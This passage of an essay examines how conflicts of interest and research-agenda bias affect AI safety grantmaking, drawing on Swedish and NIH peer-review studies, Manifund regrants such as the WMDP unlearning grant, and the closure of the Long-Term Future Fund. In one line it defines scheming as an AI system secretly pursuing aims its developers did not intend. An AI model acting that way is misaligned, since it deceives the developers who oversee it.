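If Dana votes normally, she decides the outcome alone. If she is recused, the fund rejects the proposal, even after one colleague has made enquiries and decided to support it. Worse, her colleagues would have given the same 5s to a brilliant proposal or a hopeless one, so the initial result without her vote does not depend on the proposal's quality.

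Habryka suggested giving less weight to a conflicted manager's vote, depending on how strong the other managers thought the conflict was. In the example, a half vote means Dana needs to convince at least one colleague, who then has a reason to check her claims. This takes the colleague's time, and it works only if they look for other evidence. If they raise their score just because Dana seems confident, she still decides the outcome.

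### Reviewer ties in Swedish medical funding

Evidence from Sweden suggests that recusal does not always remove the advantage of knowing a reviewer. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) studied 114 people who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. The council refused to release the applicants' scores to them until a court ruled that the scores were official documents.

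Each of the council's 11 committees had five reviewers, who scored applicants from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the project and the quality of the methods. Reviewers could not score applicants they had ties to, and the committee recorded those ties. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a reviewer.

Wennerås and Wold compared applicants of the same sex with similar publication records and adjusted for other differences such as field and university. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still scored 0.22 points higher on competence, even though that reviewer had not scored them. An applicant without a tie would have needed about three more papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. In the same analysis, a letter of recommendation was worth only 0.10 points.

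The three scores were multiplied together, so for an applicant who would otherwise have received 2.3 for competence, an extra 0.22 raised the final score by nearly 10 percent.

Wennerås and Wold concluded that the remaining reviewers had been generous to their colleague's associates. They considered whether these applicants might have been better trained. Applicants with ties did have stronger publication records on average, but they received extra points beyond what those records explained. Some of them may still have been better in ways that publication counts miss, and the remaining reviewers may have known this. The estimate also depends on only about 14 people with ties, and its margin of error is wide. The advantage could have been worth anywhere from one or two papers in a top journal to four or five.

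In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study with newer Swedish applications. After adjusting for differences between committees and between the publication habits of different fields, they found that applicants of either sex with a tie to a reviewer scored about 15 percent higher. Women, whom the reviewers in the 1997 study had marked down, now had an advantage of about 10 percent. In *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2020), they explained that they had misinterpreted how the factors in their model interacted, and so had overestimated the inequality between men and women. The correction was about gender, but the figure for ties came from the same analysis, so it is less certain too.

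Both studies relied on committee members to report their own conflicts of interest, as Sandström (2011) points out. Some applicants counted as having no ties may therefore have been friends of a reviewer who did not report the friendship. If those friendships also helped applicants, the true advantage was larger than the studies found. Sandström adds that few researchers have studied the question because funders seldom release the data.

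The Swedish results are most relevant to small teams that meet repeatedly, such as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers or the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders. A manager who sits out a vote will still work with the other managers next month, and they know whose student the applicant is. We can't infer from the studies how biased a regrantor who decides alone is, because the reviewers with ties did not score the applicants they knew.

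### Second opinions and part-funding

A second opinion is worth more from someone independent of both the applicant and the first grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes published an additional assessment by a manager with weaker ties to the grantee. For example, when Alex Zhu, a fund manager, wrote up a grant to someone he had ties to, Habryka added his own view.

Manifund's check on its regrantors' grants would probably stop an illegal grant, but might not reveal that a mentor had overrated a student. Hubinger and Hume gave each other a second opinion on Apollo. That offered some protection against Hubinger's fondness for a former trainee, but not against the influence of their shared employer's interests.

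Asking someone else to review a proposal takes time, which matters more for small grants. If an independent researcher spends two hours on the review and their time is worth $200 an hour, the review costs $400. That is 2 percent of Nanda's $19,200 grant, but 40 percent of a $1,000 grant.

Part-funding is another way to bring in other people's judgement. Kidd paid for only part of the study of AI safety organisations, partly to reduce his conflict of interest and partly to leave room for other donors. If others then put in their own money, at least one person without his ties has probably judged the project worthwhile. But they may be following his lead, as Kidd partly followed Hubinger's when he helped fund Timaeus. The project may also have to wait for the rest of its money, or never get it.

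Kidd has therefore not applied the method to every grant with a conflict. He covered the full cost of the weekend course in Australia and of the office space in Sydney, despite advising the organiser's group. He disclosed that role and the travel money he had received for speaking at Australian conferences. He thought both grants were cheap, and the group needed the office urgently. Kidd also warned that the group would soon have to find a larger, permanent funder, so someone else would have to judge the project within a couple of months.

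## Favouring one's own research agenda

Researchers can also be biased towards a stranger's proposal when it fits their own research agenda. Someone who has spent years on interpretability benefits when more people take it up, because those people cite their papers, use their tools and apply to join their team. They would also find it painful to conclude that those years had been wasted. This is an intellectual conflict of interest, meaning a stake in an idea or research agenda that could sway a decision even when the researcher has no tie to the applicant.

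Rules on conflicts of interest seldom cover favouring one's own research agenda. The NIH bars reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues, but lets them review applications from strangers who work on the same problem. Recusal would make little sense in those cases, since it would remove specialists from the decisions where their knowledge is most useful.

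An intellectual conflict of interest is hard to detect because most researchers chose their agenda for a reason. If Evan Hubinger thinks stress-testing alignment methods is the most useful work he could do, he should probably also think it a good use of other people's time. A grant for such work could come from sound judgement, bias or both. Asking him would not reveal which, because he would sincerely believe in the project either way.

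### When bias cancels out expertise

Suppose a grantmaker can fund one of two projects. The first is in a certain researcher's own area and is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 2. The second is outside that area and is worth 5. A judge who can't tell how good the first project is will fund it, because it is worth 6 on average. The researcher can tell, so they fund the first project when it is worth 10 and the second when the first is worth only 2, which gives an average of 7.5.

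Suppose the researcher adds a bonus to the score of any project in their own area. A bonus of less than 3 changes nothing, because the weak project still scores below 5. With a bonus of more than 3, the researcher always funds the project in their own area, and the average drops to 6. They can still tell which projects are weak, but this no longer affects what they fund.

In this case the biased researcher does no worse than the uninformed judge, but they can do worse if good projects in the researcher's area are rarer. If the project in that area has only a one in four chance of being worth 10, it is worth 4 on average, so the uninformed judge funds the outside project instead.

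| Average value of the funded project | Own-area project is good half the time | Own-area project is good a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed judge | 6 | 5 |
| Researcher with a bonus under 3 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Researcher with a bonus over 3 | 6 | 4 |

A strongly biased researcher is therefore most harmful in an area that deserves little money. This is awkward for alignment, where researchers disagree about which areas deserve little.

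The example also shows why donors can't detect bias by counting grants. When good projects in the researcher's own area are rare, the uninformed judge never funds that area, while an unbiased researcher does so a quarter of the time. The researcher gives more to their own area only because they can recognise its good projects.

### Expertise and bias at the NIH

Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) measured the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias on real funding decisions. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), analysed 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant, which committees of scientists had reviewed between 1992 and 2005. It counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

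To separate expertise from bias, Li needed to know how good every application was, including the rejected ones. Applicants for this grant have usually nearly finished some of the research they describe, and they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li therefore counted the citations to papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

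Good scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so Li could not simply compare related applicants with unrelated ones. Instead, she compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have scientific records similar to those of temporary members, but they have more influence, partly because they write first assessments of eight to ten applications each, compared with one or two for temporary members. If applicants with ties to more permanent members did better whatever the quality of their work, Li attributed this to bias. If quality made more difference to their chances, she attributed that to expertise.

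Li found that each additional permanent committee member whose work was related to an applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21 percent. She attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, about what an applicant would gain from being a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees were also over 50 percent more responsive to quality when an applicant's work was related to a permanent member's, so a reviewer who knew the field could reduce a weak applicant's chance of funding.

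Li then simulated what would have happened if committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, which removes both the bias and the expertise. About 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. In the published article she concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so excluding interested experts would probably have made the grants slightly worse.

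The committees differed much more from one another. In the worst quarter to a third of them, better applications were less likely to receive funding. Donors may therefore gain more by finding grantmakers with good judgement than by avoiding those with a research agenda.

Li's results are harder to apply to alignment. An NIH committee averages the votes of about 30 people, so one member's bias has limited effect, while a regrantor's bias affects the whole grant. Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators were harsher on work like their own, so researchers don't consistently favour it.

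Li's measure of quality also depends on other scientists' citations. If a whole field overrates a topic, papers on it will collect many citations, and reviewers who favour it will look well informed. Each committee covered one theme, such as cell signalling, so its members mostly chose between projects within a field. Her results are therefore a reason to let an interpretability researcher choose among interpretability projects, but much weaker evidence about whether that researcher should decide how much of a budget goes to interpretability.

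### Dan Hendrycks and the WMDP benchmark

In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 from his Manifund budget to a project on machine unlearning, which alters a trained AI model so that it loses some of its knowledge. The project targeted knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The money was to pay consultants and contractors to write test questions. The researchers had hoped for $280,000, but the fund for all regrantors had only $190,000 left.

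Hendrycks, who funded *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* through Manifund, wrote that the project could greatly reduce the danger of people misusing AI. He also praised the record of Alexander Pan, one of its two leaders, and thought the timing was good because a US government agency was about to develop standards for powerful models. Under conflicts of interest, he wrote that he would help advise the project. The proposal includes the sentence "I will also help advise this project", so Hendrycks seems to have written at least part of the application himself.

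The project became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has several dozen authors and lists Hendrycks last, the position usually given to a senior researcher who supervised the work. Nathaniel Li, the other project leader, has the same affiliation as Hendrycks. Hendrycks had disclosed that he was an adviser, but did not mention that he might be an author or that his organisation might be involved. Other researchers could have guessed that an adviser would become an author, but a donor from outside the field might not have.

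Even that disclosure is easy to miss now. In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund presents the benchmark as one of its best grants and describes it as the work of a PhD student and an undergraduate. It names Hendrycks only as the person who made the grant.

Hendrycks therefore had a tie to the people he funded as well as a stake in the idea. His published reservations were about execution, as he thought the project was complex and had to be done well in a short time. A sceptic of unlearning might have asked whether someone could restore the lost knowledge by training the model again, or whether AI companies would do better to restrict who can use their models. Hendrycks may have considered these questions and been satisfied, but a grantmaker who already believes in an approach is less likely to raise them.

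The grant seems to have achieved its aim. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that the team's unlearning method reduced a model's score on the questions to the level of random guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Researchers still use the questions to compare new methods, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). This suggests that Hendrycks was right about what unlearning research needed, but it doesn't show that unlearning deserved the money more than other safety research. His stake was most likely to affect his judgement on that second question.

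### Grants inside and outside a researcher's field

Some regrantors say they prefer their own area. Marius Hobbhahn wrote on Manifund that he had wanted to use his budget for individuals working on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. His organisation, Apollo Research, studies scheming. Joel Becker, who measured AI capabilities at METR, gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of AI systems. He said his own work had made him excited about testing AI outside standard benchmarks. Donors who disagree can give to someone else.

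But Hobbhahn later gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong and a conference venue. He found its work valuable, though he noted that it was not the kind of project he had planned to fund.

Neel Nanda's largest grant also went outside his field, interpretability. In February 2026 he gave $200,000 to Forethought, which he values for its high-level thinking about what people should do as AI advances. His other recent grants also show little sign of favouritism. Judging by the project titles, about $22,000 (5 percent) of the roughly $450,000 he gave between April 2025 and June 2026 clearly went to interpretability, paying for two software libraries and a workshop. Including every project that may have involved studying models' internals raises the share to about 13 percent.

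These figures make strong favouritism unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller bias. Interpretability projects may have needed less money or had other funders. Nanda also gave up some of his advantage as a grantmaker by funding work outside his field, because there he is more like the uninformed judge in the example.

Researchers can also have a stake in work they use but don't do themselves. Ethan Perez, for example, gave $100,000 to Forethought, whose work had influenced his own. He might count as a related reviewer by Li's measure. His experience is good evidence that Forethought's work is useful, but mainly to people who approach safety as he does.

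### Steering

Grantees may also adapt their proposals to the funder's views, either by changing the project or by describing the same project differently. This is called steering, and it can happen even if the funder never asks for it.

Some funders steer research deliberately and publicly. In its call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, starred its favourites and marked others with a dagger to show it would set a high bar for them. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid the dagger topics. These labels tell applicants which topics the foundation prefers, and other funders can see what it is likely to leave out. If the foundation has chosen well, the labels also keep people from wasting months on unpromising work.

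Applicants have to guess a regrantor's preferences from past grants and papers. Suppose an applicant has an idea worth 8 points with a 20 percent chance of funding, while a version closer to the regrantor's own research would be worth 6 points but have a 50 percent chance. An applicant who needs a salary will probably propose the second version. The regrantor never sees the better idea, and may conclude from all the competent proposals in their own area that the best people want to work there.

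Favouritism can affect researchers long before they apply. Danielle Li pointed out in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) that researchers who expect funders to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. She also worried that a "clubby" field would put off students from outside it, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Her estimate of the net benefit of expertise covers only people who applied, so it leaves out these effects.

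One regrantor's small grants probably don't steer a field much. The danger grows when one person decides where a large share of a field's money goes, or when most funders have the same views.

### Several grantmakers with different agendas

The usual remedy is to have many grantmakers who believe in different approaches. If interpretability researchers favour interpretability and people who test AI systems favour testing, both areas get money, and an applicant whom one grantmaker undervalues can go to another. A grantmaker can also fund a test of a colleague's favourite idea. After Hendrycks's grant, Hubinger and Ryan Kidd supported Fazl Barez's project to test how well unlearning methods work, as Barez acknowledged in Manifund's *Evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*.

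Separate budgets do not raise the standard within each area, though. If every grantmaker in the earlier example adds 4 points to projects in their own area, they will all fund weak projects there. The money may be spread evenly across the field, but the projects each grantmaker funds will still average 6 points instead of 7.5.

A panel that averages its members' scores can do better than one researcher deciding alone. Suppose three researchers assess a project worth 2, and only one of them works in its area. That researcher adds 4 points because the project is in their own area and gives it a 6, while the others give it a 2. The average is 3.3, so the panel instead funds a project worth 5 from outside the area. This works only if the other two can tell that the first project is weak. If they can only guess, they will give it a 6, the average for such projects, and the panel will fund it.

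The S-process works more like separate budgets, because an evaluator can support a project that their colleagues rate at zero. Funders can correct for an evaluator's bias by following someone else's advice, but only if they notice the bias.

Both methods depend on the grantmakers having different biases. A standard formula shows how much this matters when averaging their opinions:

effective number of grantmakers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

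Here *n* is the number of grantmakers and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Ten grantmakers count as ten if their errors are unrelated, but as 10 ÷ 5.5, or fewer than two, if the correlation is 0.5.

Nobody has measured this correlation among AI safety grantmakers, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Many of them have trained or taught in the same places, as Hubinger, Nanda and Hobbhahn have at MATS. Some also share an employer, as Hubinger and Perez do at Anthropic. Colleagues hear the same internal arguments about which risks matter and may overlook the same risks.

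Grantmakers also defer to each other. Five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000 in February 2026, and Manifund's list of grants suggests that Nanda's came first. The following month, four of the five gave $10,000 each to Transluce, which works on public oversight of AI. They may have reached the same conclusions separately, but if some trusted the others' judgement, a donor who counts four or five endorsements is counting some opinions more than once.

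Their other grants were more varied. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart, which trains new safety researchers through hands-on experiments, and Gavin Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. Nobody else gave either project more than $10,000. Leech also gave Apart $5,000, and Ngo gave nothing to the film. Each project got most of its money from the person who valued it most, which is how a plurality of grantmakers should work.

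Deference is hardest to avoid in small specialities. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents coordinate by predicting each other's decisions without communicating. He wrote that he had asked several people he trusted in the area and that all were positive. Asking specialists is sensible when few others understand the subject, but people who work on it have a stake in it. Someone who understood the area but had decided to work on something else would have told Larsen more about whether it deserved money.

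## Part-time researchers compared with full-time grantmakers

The Long-Term Future Fund let anyone apply at any time and relied on people with other jobs to read the applications. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. EA Funds, the project that ran it, still had only one full-time employee in 2023, Caleb Parikh.

Asya Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that five of the fund's permanent managers had left since 2020, including Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger. They generally wanted to put their other work first.

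Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund's median response time to applicants was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, so some applicants probably waited for months. An applicant with three weeks to accept a job offer would usually have had to answer the employer before hearing from the fund.

Bergal blamed the arrangement itself, because even conscientious people struggle to keep track of deadlines in a second job, and the managers had no boss who could hold them to their hours. The managers also discussed grants less than before, and she thought the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

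Bergal stepped down in 2023, when EA Funds was trying to separate itself from Open Philanthropy, where she worked. That October the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair at $120,000 to $240,000 a year. It said that part-time managers had many advantages, but that relying on them entirely made it hard to plan or move quickly. Its ideal candidate would understand alignment or another new science fairly deeply, for example from three years of research.

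Linch Zhang guessed that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year through better decisions and new donors. Even the low end of that range is about twice the top salary. But the search does not seem to have produced a lasting chair, since Parikh was leading the fund when it closed.

### Why the fund closed

Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. By then the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. He gave several reasons and stressed that other managers might not share all of them.

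One was that the fund was no longer among the few paying for AI safety work, as it had been when it started in 2017. By 2026, other grantmakers were making many grants for technical research, career changes and policy. The managers also had other work that felt more useful to them, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons.

Legal difficulties were another reason. Some of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics. They took a lot of time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Parikh found that he was limiting himself to grants the Centre could easily handle. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it. A full-time team in the same organisation would face the same problem, though the Centre and EA Funds are trying to make such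 grants easier.

Parikh's remaining reason is an argument for part-time work. He doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He is more worried that the field will overlook important ideas, and thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to learn to notice them.

Some of the managers planned to continue part-time grantmaking through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so the closure is not evidence that it had failed. They also kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to the fund's successor.

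Professional grantmakers at Longview Philanthropy also closed a public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, in 2026. It had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, with donations from over 2,000 people. Longview said that running such a fund well takes sustained time and attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors. Public funds seem to be demanding even for grantmakers who don't also do research.

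### The case for full-time staff

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened the day the old fund announced its closure. EA Funds has given it a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. It was also hiring an associate to spend more than 80 percent of their time on grants. Parikh is an adviser. As at the old fund, most grants will be below $150,000 and anyone can apply at any time.

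Two people who each spend 32 hours a week on grants work a total of 64 hours. Ten part-time managers working the five hours a week that the old fund requested would have worked only 50, and many worked less. Their hours were also less dependable. If three of the ten stopped grantmaking for four weeks to finish papers, the fund would lose 60 hours, enough to assess 20 applications at three hours each. Those 20 applicants and everyone behind them would have to wait unless someone worked extra hours later.

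Having full-time staff does not guarantee quick answers, though. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund believed that it was faster than many other funders despite its delays. Manifund's regrantors have day jobs too, but they can be quick because they don't have to answer everyone who applies.

The former manager who objected to moving money within existing social circles thought lack of time also affected which projects got funded. Busy managers relied on their own contacts and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew had a large advantage. New organisations with big budgets and unusual plans took the longest to assess, so the fund tended to support individuals or rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an organisation. If this is right, a researcher who makes grants part-time may recognise that an unfamiliar idea deserves a closer look but not have time to investigate it.

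Bergal could not always trust weaker evaluators' summaries. Because the fund relied on part-time managers and gave them little training, her experience is better evidence against hiring weaker part-timers than against hiring full-time generalists. It therefore counts less than it might seem to against this manager's wish to hire people with more time and less expertise.

Parikh, who had also been disappointed by some hires, became keener on creating junior positions with enough people to manage them. SoGive, another grantmaker, had tried something similar. Junior staff took notes and gave opinions, more experienced staff interviewed applicants, and experts mainly gave advice at key moments. The experts rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior colleague would have rejected. The arrangement saved the experts time, but they may have agreed because they saw only the junior colleague's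 account of the application, a risk that worried Bergal. SoGive's round was also small, with 26 applicants by Parikh's recollection, while the Long-Term Future Fund had about 1,000 in a year.

EA Funds relies on a different precedent, its Animal Welfare Fund, which it believes did well mainly because Karolina Sarek took a full-time role there and hired an excellent team. It cites the fund's ambitious strategy and fundraising as evidence of success. That is encouraging for a new fund that needs donors, but it doesn't show that full-time staff are better at choosing technical research.

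The new fund has yet to show that it can do better. EA Funds set no target for response times, warned that the first few months would be slow, and asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. It promised the first report before the end of 2026 but had apparently not published it by mid-November. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity can't apply its evaluation of the old fund to a new team. EA Funds has agreed to a new outside evaluation in early 2027.

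Money could also be a problem. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that the old fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, and that proposed replacements often shut down quickly or do less than planned. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million.

### The case for part-time grantmakers

Parikh argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others ignore or look down on. They also find it hard to change their minds quickly, because they have made commitments to people in the field and have to seek out information that someone doing the work would be forced to confront.

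He had been the only full-time employee of EA Funds, so he probably knew these problems firsthand. But a researcher who becomes a full-time grantmaker brings years of experience with them, so the argument about experience doesn't really count against full-time work. The fund was looking for such a person in 2023. Part-time work has the advantage only if that experience goes out of date, which probably happens slowly for general research skills and faster for knowledge of current methods.

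Existing commitments can also make it hard for researchers to change direction. A researcher with a team, a reputation and five years of papers on one method has more to lose by abandoning it than a grantmaker who has funded it twice. The researcher finds out sooner when an experiment fails, but may conclude that the method needs more time.

Parikh's argument also applies to part-time grantmakers who aren't researchers. The people whose judgement he valued at the fund spent most of their time running organisations, training newcomers, working on AI policy or doing technical research. A policy specialist who makes grants for five hours a week fits his description as well as an interpretability researcher does.

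Parikh and the critics of part-time work also have different tasks in mind. A deep understanding of alignment may be decisive when someone wants $150,000 to pursue an idea that most of the field has dismissed, but it adds little when a student with good references asks for $5,000 for computing time and needs an answer by Friday. Parikh himself says that work on small grants benefits greatly from dedicated staff.

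### The first $100,000 and the last

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. It reasons that nobody can see the whole field, so many people will know of a few good opportunities that a professional has missed. The claim does not require these people to have better judgement than the professional.

Suppose a professional grantmaker has $10 million and could give part of it to twenty researchers to regrant, split equally among them. The professional funds the best projects first, so each further $2 million does less good. The researchers have fewer good leads, so they run out sooner. The table shows how much good each $100,000 does, in points.

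| | First $2 million | Second $2 million | Third $2 million | Fourth $2 million | Fifth $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Twenty researchers | 40 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If the professional spends everything, the total is 6,000 points. If the researchers spend the last $2 million instead, at $100,000 each, it produces 800 points rather than 400, and the total rises by nearly 7 percent. Using the researchers therefore helps even though they are much worse grantmakers than the professional on average.

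Giving each of the twenty researchers another $100,000 would be a mistake. Each researcher's second $100,000 is worth 25 points and would replace professional grants worth 40, so together they would lose 300 of the 400 points they had gained.

Even the first $100,000 each may bring no gain, for several reasons:

- **The professional would have funded the same projects.** The researchers' grants then only free the professional's money for the next-best projects, which are worth 20 points or less per $100,000. If this is true of half the researchers' grants, half the gain disappears.
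- **Too few of the researchers have good leads.** If ten of them make grants worth 40 points and the other ten make grants worth nothing, they average 20, the same as the professional's last grants. It is hard to tell in advance who has good leads, as Joel Becker found when he overestimated his own.
- **The researchers' time is too valuable.** At $1,000 an hour, 60 hours of grantmaking cost as much as $60,000 in ordinary grants. If ordinary grants do as much good as the professional's last ones, that is 12 points, more than half of the 20 points each researcher gains.
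- **The professional has too little money.** With a budget of only $2 million, the professional's last $100,000 is still worth 100 points.

The last condition matters most for the new Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million and should still have excellent projects left to support when that money runs out. Manifund's claim is more plausible when the comparison is with a foundation as large as Coefficient Giving. Such a foundation could hire more grantmakers instead of handing out budgets, but Manifund argues that hiring, training and managing them would be slow.

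The claim is also about "many people", not researchers in particular. An investor in a city with few AI safety funders may know of better overlooked projects than someone at Google DeepMind does.

Part-time and professional grantmakers can also fund the same project in turn. According to Manifund, Neel Nanda gave $8,000 to start Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research in 2024. Austin Chen mentioned the project in a post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

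### Arrangements in between

Researchers can advise a full-time grantmaker without making any decisions. One reader of Bergal's reflections suggested a pool of experts who would answer fund managers' questions for at most two hours a week. An adviser who reached that limit every week would spend about 100 hours a year, more than the 60 Manifund wants from its regrantors, so advising takes less time than regranting only if there are few questions. It suits narrow technical questions, such as whether an experiment could distinguish between two explanations. But the grantmaker has to realise there is something to ask, and won't hear about promising people unless the adviser thinks to mention them.

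Evaluators at Lightcone Commons also advise, but they compare many applications in each round, which is better suited to dividing a large sum among projects than to checking one experiment.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, guest managers helped decide on applications for a limited time. Newer managers took up more of Bergal's time, which is a drawback of short terms. Suppose she spent an hour on each application from a manager in their first month, 30 minutes in their second, 20 minutes in their third and so on. She would average about 25 minutes per application for a guest who stayed six months, but only about 9 minutes for a manager who stayed two years. Guest terms therefore make most sense for a temporary rush of applications or as a trial for a permanent role. Hubinger and Zhang both became permanent managers after serving as guests.

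The US National Science Foundation recruits some programme officers from universities for a limited period, after which they return to their old jobs. These "rotators" know current research and can give grantmaking their full attention, but they give up a year or more of their own research. If an hour of a scientist's research is worth $200, a year of 2,000 hours is worth $400,000, or 2 percent of a $20 million budget. At $1,000 an hour, the year is worth $2 million, or 10 percent.

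Hiring a rotator would be an expensive way to decide on small stipends, but could be worthwhile for a foundation planning a large research programme. Alignment researchers might be reluctant to leave a field that changes so quickly, and afterwards they would have to work with the people they had turned down.

Employees of AI companies who have at least $50,000 of their own money to donate in 2026 can give it through Manifund. They choose the projects, and Manifund handles the agreements, payments and legal requirements. They can support independent researchers and invest in or lend to companies. JueYan Zhang, for example, arranged a $400,000 investment in Equistamp. Grants to individuals and companies were among the most troublesome for Parikh at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

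Part-time grantmaking suits early and unusual projects by people the researcher already knows. EA Funds agrees that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better opportunities than its own fund does. But these donors do not have to read applications from strangers, so applicants without such contacts still need a fund that reads them.
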